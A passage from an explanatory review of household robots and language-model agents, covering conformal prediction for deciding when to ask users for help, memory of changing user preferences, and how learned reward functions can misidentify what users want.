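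These probabilities tend to be more realistic than stated confidence, but they can still be far too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-4B was right only 16% of the time. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 78 percentage points, and its probabilities differed by 50.

To correct for this, engineers collect calibration cases, which are example tasks for which they know the right option. They give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option, so a high score means the model thought the right option unlikely. With *N* cases and a tolerated error rate of *ε*, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉ when the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. (The brackets mean "round up".)

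With 99 cases and an error target of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. It acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks for help.

Suppose the user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are three bowls on the counter. The model assigns 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.31 to the ceramic one, 0.11 to the metal one, and the rest to the other options. The plastic and ceramic bowls are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the user means. If the ceramic bowl were in the cupboard and the model assigned 0.82 to the plastic one, the robot would put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

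If the new task comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right option stays on the robot's list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model often gives the right option a low probability, the method keeps more options and the robot asks more questions.

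Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment. If each of five steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, all five would be right only 59% of the time. To make the 90% apply to the whole task, Ren and colleagues score each calibration task by the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability.

### What the guarantee covers

The robot's list is guaranteed to contain the right option at least 90% of the time, averaged over tasks like those used for calibration. For the robot to complete 90% of its tasks, the user must also answer its questions correctly, the description of the scene must be accurate, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step.

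An average can hide large differences between users. If the robot's list contains the right option 99% of the time in nine households and 9% of the time in a tenth, the average is 90%. The tenth household is probably the one with unusual habits, where the robot most needs to ask. Engineers could calibrate the robot for that household alone, but someone would have to label the cases. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

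The 90% guarantee covers all tasks together, so the robot can be right less often than that when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks about 60 tasks out of 100 and gets them all right with the user's help. It could get 10 of the other 40 wrong and still meet the target, an error rate of 25% on the tasks it handles alone.

A robot in a home may also face tasks quite unlike the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the underlying assumption is less plausible when decisions follow one another, as they do in a kitchen where yesterday's tidying determines what is on the counter today. An outdated memory of the user can cause the same problem, since the robot may be as confident as before but wrong more often.

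The right option must also be on the list. If the language model leaves it out, the robot depends on option E, "not listed". When E stays on the list, the user can supply the missing action, but if the model gives E too little probability, the robot may go ahead with a wrong option. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) reports a version of this problem with teams of robots. As the team grew, a single model planning for all the robots had trouble proposing valid joint actions and often chose "not listed". The researchers instead had each robot choose in turn from a fixed list of its own possible actions.

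The method counts every error equally, whether the robot uses the wrong cup or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Engineers could set a stricter target for dangerous actions, but they would need enough examples of those actions. An error target of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer cases, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the cutoff, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask.

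### KnowNo's results

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots using PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy food and disliked sweets, but the model was told only some of these preferences. In the other, a mobile robot fetched and disposed of objects in an office kitchen. The target success rates were 75% and 85%, respectively. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a chosen level. The researchers adjusted that level so that both methods planned equally well.

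| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met both targets, and the share of steps in which it asked for help was 14 percentage points lower than Simple Set's. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because it could not always carry out a correct plan. It also needed a lot of help, asking at least one question in 92% of trials in the food-sorting experiment.

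The researchers also tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks without the physical robot. This model tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks. A weak model can therefore meet the target by passing most decisions to the user.

### Reducing unnecessary questions

Many of KnowNo's questions were about instructions that were already clear. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to prevent this by having the model reason about the ambiguity first. They gave a language model 400 example tasks with the correct options and had it explain why those options were right. When a new instruction arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model reasons through the new case in the same way before judging its options.

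They compared this method with KnowNo on 200 household tasks, some involving hazards, using GPT-4 for both. They set a target of 85% for the versions that used conformal prediction.

| Method | Right option included | Asked for help | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong when it did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
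| Introspective planning alone | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

(The last two columns are shares of the clear tasks and of the tasks where the robot did not ask, respectively.) KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it was wrong in more than a third of the tasks it handled without asking. The robot was much better at telling clear instructions from ambiguous ones when it reasoned first.

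Introspective planning also did better without conformal prediction than with it. When the model just named the plausible options, its list was exactly right 93% of the time, compared with 58% with conformal prediction, which applies one threshold to every task. The simpler version offers no guarantee, but an engineer with 400 labelled cases could measure how often it is wrong. Like the guarantee, that measurement would be informative mainly when new tasks resemble the old ones. The advantage of conformal prediction is that the engineer can choose the error rate in advance.

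*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces the number of questions by penalising the planner during training when a wrong option clears the threshold along with the right one. The planner was Gemma3-1B, a very small language model, which moved a simulated robot around a grid. With a target of 95%, the untrained model had to ask at every step. Ordinary training on correct plans cut this to 12.7% of steps, and the new method cut it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from making the model better at the task.

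In the same experiments, the model trained with the new method asked for help more often as the target rose, from 1.0% of steps at a target of 85% to 4.4% at 90% and 13.3% at 96%. In 80 missions in a different grid with different objects, it still exceeded its 95% target, although the theory does not guarantee this.

### When the robot cannot do what the user wants

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever option the user picks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then judges which results match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and conformal prediction decides which options to keep:

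- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide it through the task, and learns from the correction.

The model tended not to choose "none of the above". In one example, the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements offered to the model lead to the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model tended to choose that hole without accounting for the possibility that the user was left-handed. Yuan and colleagues had it first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the movements under each meaning. The probability that the user was left-handed then counted towards "none of the above".

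The researchers calibrated the system on 80 cases and tested it on 40, half of them with ambiguous instructions. When the task was to put a cup in one of two bins, an earlier method that selected movements without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points if the instruction was clear but by only 15 if it was ambiguous. Letting the robot ask questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases.

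The new method also needed less physical help. In the cup task, a person had to help during 6% of the robot's steps, counting each question as one step. That compares with 10% when a person watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit, and 16% when the robot requested help because several trained versions of its controller disagreed about how to move. Such disagreement is a poor sign that the robot needs help, since there may be many good ways to pick up a cup.

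### Leaving objects alone

Sometimes the user wants the robot to leave an object where it is. In most tests of tidying robots, every object belongs on one of the available shelves. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) introduces a benchmark, APOR, in which some objects should stay unplaced.

The APOLLO system trains a small model on five earlier arrangements that one user made in one room. For each object, the small model assigns a probability to every surface and to leaving the object alone. If the two highest probabilities are less than 0.05 apart, APOLLO passes the object to a large language model, which uses the ContextSortLM method described earlier. Otherwise, it chooses the small model's most probable option, and it never asks the user in either case.

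A language model generated the data for APOR by playing 30 users of ten types, including a type that fills every surface and a type that puts out very little. The model left so many objects unplaced that the researchers randomly removed 60% of them from the test. The results therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices and are weak evidence of how often real people want things left alone. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

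| Method | All objects | Objects that belong on a surface | Objects to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Small model | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

These scores are low. Judging by the share of unplaced objects for each type of user, a robot that never touched anything would get roughly 30% right overall and beat the large language model. The small model would beat that robot too, but it misplaced or ignored more than four in five of the objects that belonged somewhere. APOLLO passed 57% of objects to the large model, which improved its placements by 8 percentage points but made it 9 points worse at leaving things alone. APOLLO's main advantage over using the large model for everything was speed, at an estimated 11.6 seconds per case compared with 20.3.

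Collin and Ayub also tested APOLLO on PARSEC, the benchmark of real people's arrangements, where every object has a place. APOLLO put 61% of objects on the right surface, compared with 59% for either model alone, and passed only 23% of objects to the large model.

The large model can add general knowledge about households, but its information about this user comes from the same five arrangements the small model has, so querying it is no substitute for asking the user.

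APOR's scoring also treats moving an object wrongly as no worse than wrongly leaving it out, although a wrong move can be much worse for the user. Someone can put away a mug that the robot left on the desk, but they may have to search the house for keys that it put in a drawer. APOLLO's uncertainty test ignores this difference too. If the small model assigns a probability of 0.30 to one drawer and at most 0.20 to any other choice, the gap is large enough for the robot to put the keys in that drawer. With the point values from the sheet of paper, this action would be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11, so the robot should have left the keys alone or asked.

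## Remembering preferences and revising them when they change

A robot that asked its user yesterday what to do with a scribbled sheet of paper shouldn't have to ask again today. Many agents built on language models therefore keep a file of short notes about each user. They retrieve these notes when a new request comes in, act on them, and correct them if the user objects.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this cycle, called PAHF. In their example, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent's memory is empty, so it asks what it is, brings her a Coke and stores the answer. The next day, Kate mentions that she is sleepy and asks for a drink. The agent brings another Coke, Kate tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and it stores that too. On the third day, Kate is sleepy again and the agent brings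 tea, but she has since switched to coffee, so it has to revise the note.

The steps work as follows:

- **Write.** A language model judges whether the user's remark contains anything personal ("thank you" does not) and condenses it into a short note. The software then looks for an existing note with a similar meaning. If it finds one, the model merges the two into a new text that replaces the old one. Otherwise, it adds the note to the file.
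- **Retrieve.** For a new request, the software fetches the few notes closest in meaning to the request and the scene. The model summarises whatever is relevant.
- **Act.** The agent chooses an action, or first asks one question if the notes don't settle the matter.
- **Correct.** If the user objects, the objection goes through the writing step like any other remark.

Merging notes can lose information. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, the agent's memory records that Avery's favourite drink is herbal tea, or iced tea when thirsty. Avery then announces a complete change of preferences, with coffee replacing herbal tea. The next time Avery asks for a favourite drink, the agent's summary mentions only coffee. Either the merge deleted the exception about thirst or the summary left it out. The loss may not matter after such a sweeping announcement, but most people who stop liking herbal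 tea still want something cold when they are thirsty.

### A test with a change in the middle

Preference drift is a change over time in what a user wants, whether it comes from a new diet, a new job or the robot's own influence. To test how agents handle it, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o play 40 users with preferences about drinks, snacks, storage and other household matters. Many preferences depended on the situation. Alex, for example, usually wants black coffee, but herbal tea when drowsy and iced water when dehydrated. The researchers made the preferences unusual so that agents could not guess them from common sense.

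The agent read a description of the scene and the request, then chose one of four actions. No robot carried out the choice, so the results concern only what the agent decided to do. The test had four phases:

1. The agent starts with an empty memory and works through 30 tasks per user, five times over, with feedback.
2. It does 30 new tasks per user with no feedback, relying on its memory.
3. The users' preferences are now the opposite of what they were, and the tasks from the first phase return, again with feedback. Alex now wants an energy drink when drowsy.
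4. The agent does another set of tasks without feedback, this time scored against the new preferences.

The table shows the success rates in the two phases without feedback.

| Agent | Before the change (phase 2) | After the change (phase 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

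After the user's preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions did nine points worse than an agent with no memory. It had learned to ask when its notes didn't cover a request, but by the third phase it had a note for nearly everything, so it rarely asked. Its notes were now wrong, and because it couldn't learn from the user's objections, it used the same notes in the final test, while the agent with no memory made a fresh guess each time.

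The agent with no memory cannot learn, yet its score rose by more than 12 points, so part of the gap must have arisen because the new preferences were easier to guess. For example, an energy drink is a more obvious choice for a drowsy person than herbal tea. Outdated notes did less harm in the paper's second test, on online shopping, where the agent that only asked questions scored 56.0% after the change and the agent with no memory scored 27.0%.

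Adding questions to corrections made little difference to the final scores. The two agents that received corrections were 2.6 points apart before the change and 0.5 after it, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.7 points on each score. Questions helped mainly during the learning phases, when the agent that used both questions and corrections made the fewest mistakes. An agent that learns only from corrections has to bring the wrong drink before it can learn which one is right.

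The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4.1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, though both are now old. With questions and corrections, it scored 82.3% before the preferences changed and 78.8% after. With questions only, its score fell from 52.8% to 35.1%, almost exactly as GPT-4o's had. GPT-4.1 made better use of corrections than GPT-4o but was no better at detecting that its notes were out of date.

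### How many mistakes to expect

Liang and colleagues also derived a limit on the number of mistakes an agent should make if it uses both kinds of feedback. The limit depends on five quantities:

- *T* is the number of tasks.
- *K* is the largest number of times the user's preferences change.
- *γ* (gamma) is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, meaning that even the best choice based on what the agent knows has a substantial chance of being wrong.
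- *k* is the number of questions the agent may ask on each ambiguous task.
- *m* is the number of possible answers to each question.

The expected number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

*K* + *γT* / *m*^*k*

"Of the order of" means that the true limit may be a constant multiple of this. The first term covers the one mistake the agent makes after each change, before the user corrects it. The second covers mistakes on ambiguous tasks, where each question divides the chance of a mistake by *m*.

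Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks, 30 of them ambiguous, and the user's preferences change twice. The agent can ask three yes-or-no questions on each ambiguous task. The first term is 2 and the second is 30 / 2³ = 3.75, so the agent should make about six mistakes, up to constants. With only one yes-or-no question per task, the second term would be 15. The experiment also allowed only one question per task, but that question could offer more than two answers.

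The proof also shows why questions cannot replace corrections. A user might switch from tea to coffee once, at a random point in 100 tasks, and make requests that sound the same before and after. An agent that is never told about its mistakes can do no better than bring tea for the first 50 tasks and coffee for the rest. It will be wrong on every task between the halfway point and the actual switch, about 25 on average, while an agent that receives corrections will make only one mistake.

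### What the limit takes for granted

The most important assumption is that users answer truthfully and correct every mistake. If a user corrects only one mistake in four, the agent will make four mistakes on average before it learns of a change, and the first term in the example rises from 2 to 8. A mistaken correction can do more damage because it overwrites a note that was right. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF cannot handle inconsistent feedback. CLIPR offers some protection by checking each revised rule against the user's earlier verdicts, but if the user's preference has changed, those verdicts would count against the correct revision.

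The proof also assumes that the agent can learn everything it needs to know about a change from one correction. In the experiment, however, users' preferences changed in many areas at once, and an agent that learns Alex now wants energy drinks still doesn't know which shelf to use for the cereal. A change that affects twenty unrelated preferences is closer to twenty changes than to one.

The assumption about questions is also demanding, because each answer must cut the chance of a mistake to 1/*m* of what it was, and halving the options does not generally do this. If the sixteen ways to prepare an apple are equally likely, three yes-or-no questions narrow them to two. The agent then still has a 50% chance of being wrong, while the assumption requires at most 12.5%. On 30 such tasks, it would make about 15 mistakes instead of fewer than four. The formula is therefore more useful for showing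 which kind of feedback fixes which kind of mistake than for predicting how many mistakes a household robot will make.

### Retrieving a memory without using it

An agent can also have the right information in its memory and fail to act on it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens with MEMENTO, a test in which a simulated robot moves objects around in 12 homes. The robot does each task twice. The first time, the instruction describes the object and explains what it means to the user. The second time, the user might ask only for "my favourite mug", with a similar mug nearby. The goal is the same both times, so any drop in success comes from having to rely on memory.

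The researchers made the task as easy as they could by giving the robot perfect perception and reliable skills, and by ensuring that the relevant memory was always among the five it retrieved. GPT-4o's success rate still fell from 95.0% with full instructions to 85.1% when it needed one memory and 63.9% when it needed two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 94.0% to 63.7% and 33.3%. Both models are old, and current ones may well do better.

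If GPT-4o handled each memory independently with an 85.1% chance of success, it would succeed on about 72% of tasks that need two memories (0.851 × 0.851). Its actual score was lower, which suggests that combining memories is itself difficult. However, the scores on these tasks are consistent with a set of only 36 tasks, in which case the difference is about three tasks.

The agents were good at remembering what a single object meant to the user but bad at remembering routines such as "my remote work setup". When they failed, they often relied on common sense instead of their memory. One agent, asked to set up for playtime, put the toys on a table in the TV room, although its memory recorded that the user wanted them on the bench. An agent asked for an "afternoon refresh setup" also ignored its memory, but it chose a jug and a cup, which happened to be what the user wanted.

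Retrieving more memories made the agents worse, even though the one they needed was always among them. Summarising the memories didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o scored 83.3% with either full records or summaries, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 63.3% with full records to 43.3% with summaries. The full records included the steps the robot had taken, which the small model apparently used as a worked example. Kwon and colleagues got better results by keeping the full records and adding a separate profile of the user's objects and routines.

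### Organising memory around objects

*Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026) presents POLAR, a system that builds its memory around individual objects. Each object is linked to short statements about what it means to the user and to notes from earlier searches, such as which rooms were not worth checking. The links are dated so that the system can favour recent information.

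When a user says "Bring my trip to-go!", POLAR finds the five statements closest in meaning, follows their links to the objects, and uses a model to infer which object the user means. In the paper's example, the phrase refers to a backpack for one user, headphones for another and a travel guide for a third.

In the tests, a simulated robot had to find its way through a home using camera images and stop within two metres of the right object. The researchers compared POLAR with a robot that had no history and with one that received 15 unprocessed past interactions, including the relevant one. These are the success rates with GPT-5:

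| What made the task hard | No history | Unprocessed history | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clue was in one past interaction | 8.33% | 24.39% | 24.49% |
| The clues were spread over two or three | 6.25% | 18.42% | 20.59% |
| There were similar objects in the home | 25.00% | 25.00% | 37.50% |
| The user's habits had changed | 4.55% | 7.69% | 13.51% |

These scores are far below GPT-4o's on MEMENTO, partly because this robot had to recognise the object and navigate to it by sight. With GPT-5, POLAR's organised memory did better than the unprocessed history when similar objects were present and when habits had changed, but no better when the clue was in one place.

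The result for changed habits is encouraging but weak. A score of 13.51% could come from as few as 5 successes in 37 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini did no better on these tasks with POLAR (11.54%) than with the unprocessed history (11.76%). Dating each piece of information is sensible, but we can't tell from these results how much the dates contributed.

### Changes that the user never announces

POLAR's dates help only if the agent detects that new information affects old information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chat assistants can do this. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. If the user then asks for a plan for the week's commute, the assistant should not suggest cycling, even though the user never said they had stopped.

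The best of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of such cases correctly. Its score depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as where the user lives, the model correctly said that the old information was out of date in 92% of cases if asked directly. It took the change into account in 71% of practical requests, but in only 30% of cases where the question was worded as if the old fact still held. A household robot would face the same problem if a user whose preferences had changed asked for "the usual" out of habit.

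The failure often happens after the agent has found the right information. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that use software tools. The memories they retrieved included the latest value in 55 trials, but they acted on it in only 30 of those.

One remedy is to deal with the conflict when the new information arrives. Chao and colleagues built a system that looks for old notes the new information might affect, including notes on other subjects, and marks each one as current, out of date, replaced or uncertain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the score on practical requests, the kind a robot would mostly receive, was still only 32% to 43%.

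### Has the preference changed, or only the situation?

Suppose Kate's robot brings her a Coke and she says, "No, tea." She could mean several things, and each calls for a different change to the robot's memory.

| What Kate means | What the robot should do with its note about Coke |
|---|---|
| She has gone off Coke | Replace it |
| She wants tea when she is sleepy | Keep it and add the exception |
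| She fancies tea just this once | Leave it alone |
| She never liked Coke much | Delete it, and doubt whatever led to it |

If a robot replaces its note of a user's preference whenever the user asks for something different, it will bring tea for weeks because the user wanted tea one sleepy afternoon. If it records every such request as an exception instead, it will end up with a long list of special cases and a general rule that no longer applies to anything.

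PAHF prompts a language model to distinguish changes in preference from exceptions. The model is instructed to look for phrases such as "now I prefer" and not to treat a remark like "I like X when tired" as a change. The simulated users made this easy by explaining themselves. In one sample dialogue, a simulated user named Avery says that an earlier preference has changed. A real person who is handed the wrong drink may not explain why it is wrong. The robot could then ask whether the correction applies from now on or just today, but PAHF asks questions only before it acts.

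Several recent systems try to store each preference with the situation it applies to. *SimGuide* (2026) gives each user several sets of preferences, for example one for work, because a single list doesn't show which preferences apply when. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether an assistant can set aside a preference that is still valid but doesn't suit the occasion. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a choice may not reflect the user's own taste, as when someone buys a gift for a friend.

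*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler distinction on a real robot arm, storing lasting preferences in a profile and keeping temporary requests within the current conversation. If the user changes their mind, the system replaces or removes the entry. In a sandwich-making test, the robot chose all 24 steps correctly using a preference from an earlier conversation, and 20 of 24 after the user revised that preference.

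### Letting old evidence fade

Instead of interpreting each remark, an agent can wait to see what the user does next. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, take this approach in a smart-home assistant that learns which devices to switch on. It finds past requests similar to the current one and gives each a weight:

weight = similarity³ × e^(−0.1 × days since the request)

A past request loses about half its weight in a week. To estimate the probability that the user wants a device on, the assistant divides the total weight of the past requests where the user wanted it on by the total weight of all past requests.

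Suppose the user has said "make the room comfortable" on five evenings in a row and wanted the ceiling light on each time, but on the sixth they want it off. On the seventh, the assistant still puts the probability of "on" at 79%, so a single unusual evening doesn't change its behaviour. If the user keeps wanting the light off, the probability falls to 64%, then 53%, then 44%. If the assistant switches when this falls below 50%, the user has to correct it on four evenings before it adapts. PAHF could adapt after one correction, but a single unusual evening could also mislead it.

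Lim and colleagues compared AdaHome with a method that retrieves past interactions and puts them in the model's prompt, testing both on 30 scripted sequences of eight requests. After a temporary deviation, AdaHome returned to the old preference 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the retrieval method. After a lasting change, AdaHome adopted the new preference every time, compared with 30% of the time for the retrieval method. When the retrieval method did adapt, it took an average of 2.0 requests, compared with 2.6 for AdaHome.

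Fading old requests works for one-off deviations and permanent changes, but not for situations that come back after a long gap. After four weeks, a request has only 6% of its original weight, so what the user wanted the last time they were ill would count for very little the next time.

### When an old routine returns

In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes where one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. During each illness, some of the resident's things end up in different rooms. The robot isn't told about the illness and can look in up to three rooms for each object it has to find. A robot that learns where its user likes to keep a glass has the same problem, though where a glass ends up isn't quite a preference.

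Some versions of the robot kept a record of every sighting. Others could consult only a set of written notes, which a language model revised each night. Accuracy is how often the robot found a relocated object in the first room it checked. The table shows how far accuracy fell on the first day of each illness, compared with the four days before.

| Memory | Fall at first illness | Fall at second illness |
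|---|---|---|
| List of every room where the object has been, newest first | 59 points | 31 points |
| Language model with the full record of sightings | 47 points | 25 points |
| Language model with written notes only | 51 points | 48 points |

The robots that kept their sightings did much better during the second illness than the first, while the one with only notes had retained almost nothing useful. When the researchers deleted the sightings from the first illness, the simple list of rooms did as badly during the second illness as it had during the first. The comparison covers only three homes, with 4 to 11 questions each on the first day of the second illness.

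The notes failed because they left out the reason for the change. In a larger set of ten homes, the language models wrote 426 notes that correctly recorded where objects had gone during the illness. None mentioned that anyone was ill. Most gave a time of day or "always" as the condition, so they described a temporary, recurring pattern as an ordinary habit.

In eight further runs, the researchers told the model that the resident was ill, and it used this to predict the new room correctly in 47 of 59 cases on the first day. But in seven of those runs, it later dropped the illness from its notes. In one, it did so after seeing the resident in the office once, while recording in the same update that the resident's glass was now on the bedroom nightstand.

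A model that summarizes its observations has to select what to keep before it is clear which situations will recur. Storing the original observations avoids this selection, and in this study they took up less than 75 kilobytes a day. The drawback for the user is that they form a detailed and growing record of life at home.

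## How an agent comes to hold a wrong idea of what the user wants

A robot can store every observation it makes and still misread a preference, which means forming a wrong belief about what the user wants and then acting on it competently. An out-of-date memory can cause this, but it can also happen when the user's preferences never change. The evidence may fit several preferences equally well, or the robot may learn a feature that merely accompanied the one the user cares about. The robot may also be wrong about how the user's behaviour relates to their wishes. Or what the language model learned about typical users may outweigh the evidence about this user.

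### When the evidence fits several preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal, and found that there can be a great many. A function that scores every outcome zero is one of them, because no behaviour then beats any other. They suggested picking a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero function, but it only breaks ties and adds no information about the user.

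Suppose a user always eats apples washed and whole. Two invented reward functions explain this equally well:

| Apple | Cares most about washing | Cares most about having it whole |
|---|---|---|
| Washed and whole | 10 | 10 |
| Washed and sliced | 8 | 2 |
| Unwashed and whole | 2 | 8 |
| Unwashed and sliced | 0 | 0 |

The favourite beats the runner-up by two points in both columns, so Ng and Russell's tie-break can't decide between them either. On an ordinary day, the robot serves the right apple whichever column it believes, so it could watch ordinary breakfasts for a year without learning which column is correct. But suppose the water is cut off and the kitchen contains one unwashed apple and a tub of washed slices. The robot will serve the slices if it believes the first column and the whole apple if it believes the second.

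Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If the robot doubles every score or adds five to each, it will still make the same choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a fuller list of changes that leave the ranking of all possible behaviours in an environment unchanged. For example, the robot could add five points when the user arrives at the sink and subtract them when the user leaves.

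They also recall an encouraging result about "noisily rational" people, who choose better options more often but sometimes slip, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a robot knows exactly how often such a person does each thing in each situation, the slips resolve all but the harmless ambiguity. With the scores above and the simplest version of the formula, a user who cares most about washing would end up with washed slices about 12% of the time and an unwashed whole apple about 0.03% of the time. For the other user, the figures would be reversed. A few dozen breakfasts would probably be enough to tell the two users apart.

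But this works only if the user's slips follow from their preferences. Someone who slices an apple because the knife is already out tells the agent nothing about their preferences on washing. It is safer for the agent to watch the user choose in a situation where the candidate preferences would lead to different actions, as in the example of the tin of beans in the fridge, or to describe such a situation and ask.

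### When the robot learns a feature that came along with the right one

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants a robot to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the robot moves once towards a large red box and once towards a small blue one, and the user picks the first movement. The robot may learn to fetch large boxes or red ones, because the user's choices fit both preferences.

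However many of these comparisons the user makes, the robot can't tell whether the user cares about size or redness. Let the reward be *s* × size + *c* × redness, and suppose the large red box is one unit ahead on both. The difference in reward between the two movements is then *s* + *c*, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on that difference. It gives the user's choice a probability of 88% if *s* = 2 and *c* = 0, if *s* = 0 and *c* = 2, or if *s* = 5 and *c* = −3. Since each choice has the same probability under all three, even a thousand choices don't change the robot's relative confidence in them.

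Now the user chooses between a large blue box and a small red one. The difference in favour of the large box is *s* − *c*, so the robot that cares about size expects the user to pick it with a probability of 88%, and the robot that cares about colour expects 12%. If the user picks the large box, this choice multiplies the odds in favour of size by about 7.4.

In practice, two features rarely vary together perfectly, but a robot can still learn the wrong one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with three simulated robots. Each had a different task: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, or scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program used the true reward function to choose the better attempt in each of 52,326 pairs. A network learned a reward function from these choices,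 and the robot then practised to maximise the learned reward. For comparison, other robots practised with the true reward.

| Task | New comparisons the network predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot went wrong because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the recorded attempts. The network could therefore score an attempt by how far the spoon was in front of the mouth, counting positions behind the mouth as negative, instead of by its distance from the mouth. Lower numbers were better. A spoon at the lips correctly scored better than one 10 centimetres in front, but a spoon 10 centimetres past the lips scored better still, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's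 head.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, fast movement was slightly more common in good attempts than in bad ones, so the robot earned a very high score by spinning much faster than anything recorded. All three networks scored the robot's bad behaviour above that of a robot trained on the true reward. For feeding, the network gave the bad behaviour 277 and the other robot's behaviour 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129. Practice had therefore raised the score as intended, and the fault lay in the learned reward function.

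This also explains how a network can predict almost every new comparison and still produce bad behaviour. The new comparisons came from the same kinds of attempt as the old ones, and few of those attempts put a spoon behind anyone's head. A robot that searches for the highest score will choose actions whose reward the network overestimates, including actions that no recording covers.

Tien and colleagues tried several changes:

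- **More comparisons** raised success at feeding from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%.
- **Removing irrelevant measurements**, such as joint angles, helped the reaching robot a great deal. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the position of the spoon relative to the mouth does matter and the network had only used it wrongly.
- **Adding a relevant measurement** that stated directly whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved scratching. The network already had the information it needed to work this out, but had failed to combine it.
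- **Collecting new comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour**, over 50 rounds, did not solve the problem in a preliminary test.

Hiding relevant information from the network made the robot perform worse. When the network couldn't detect the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and it succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network could detect the food. Inconsistent choices by the simulated user also made the robot's behaviour worse, but this didn't show in the prediction scores. One network predicted 99.5% of new comparisons correctly but produced worse behaviour than another that predicted 98.5%.

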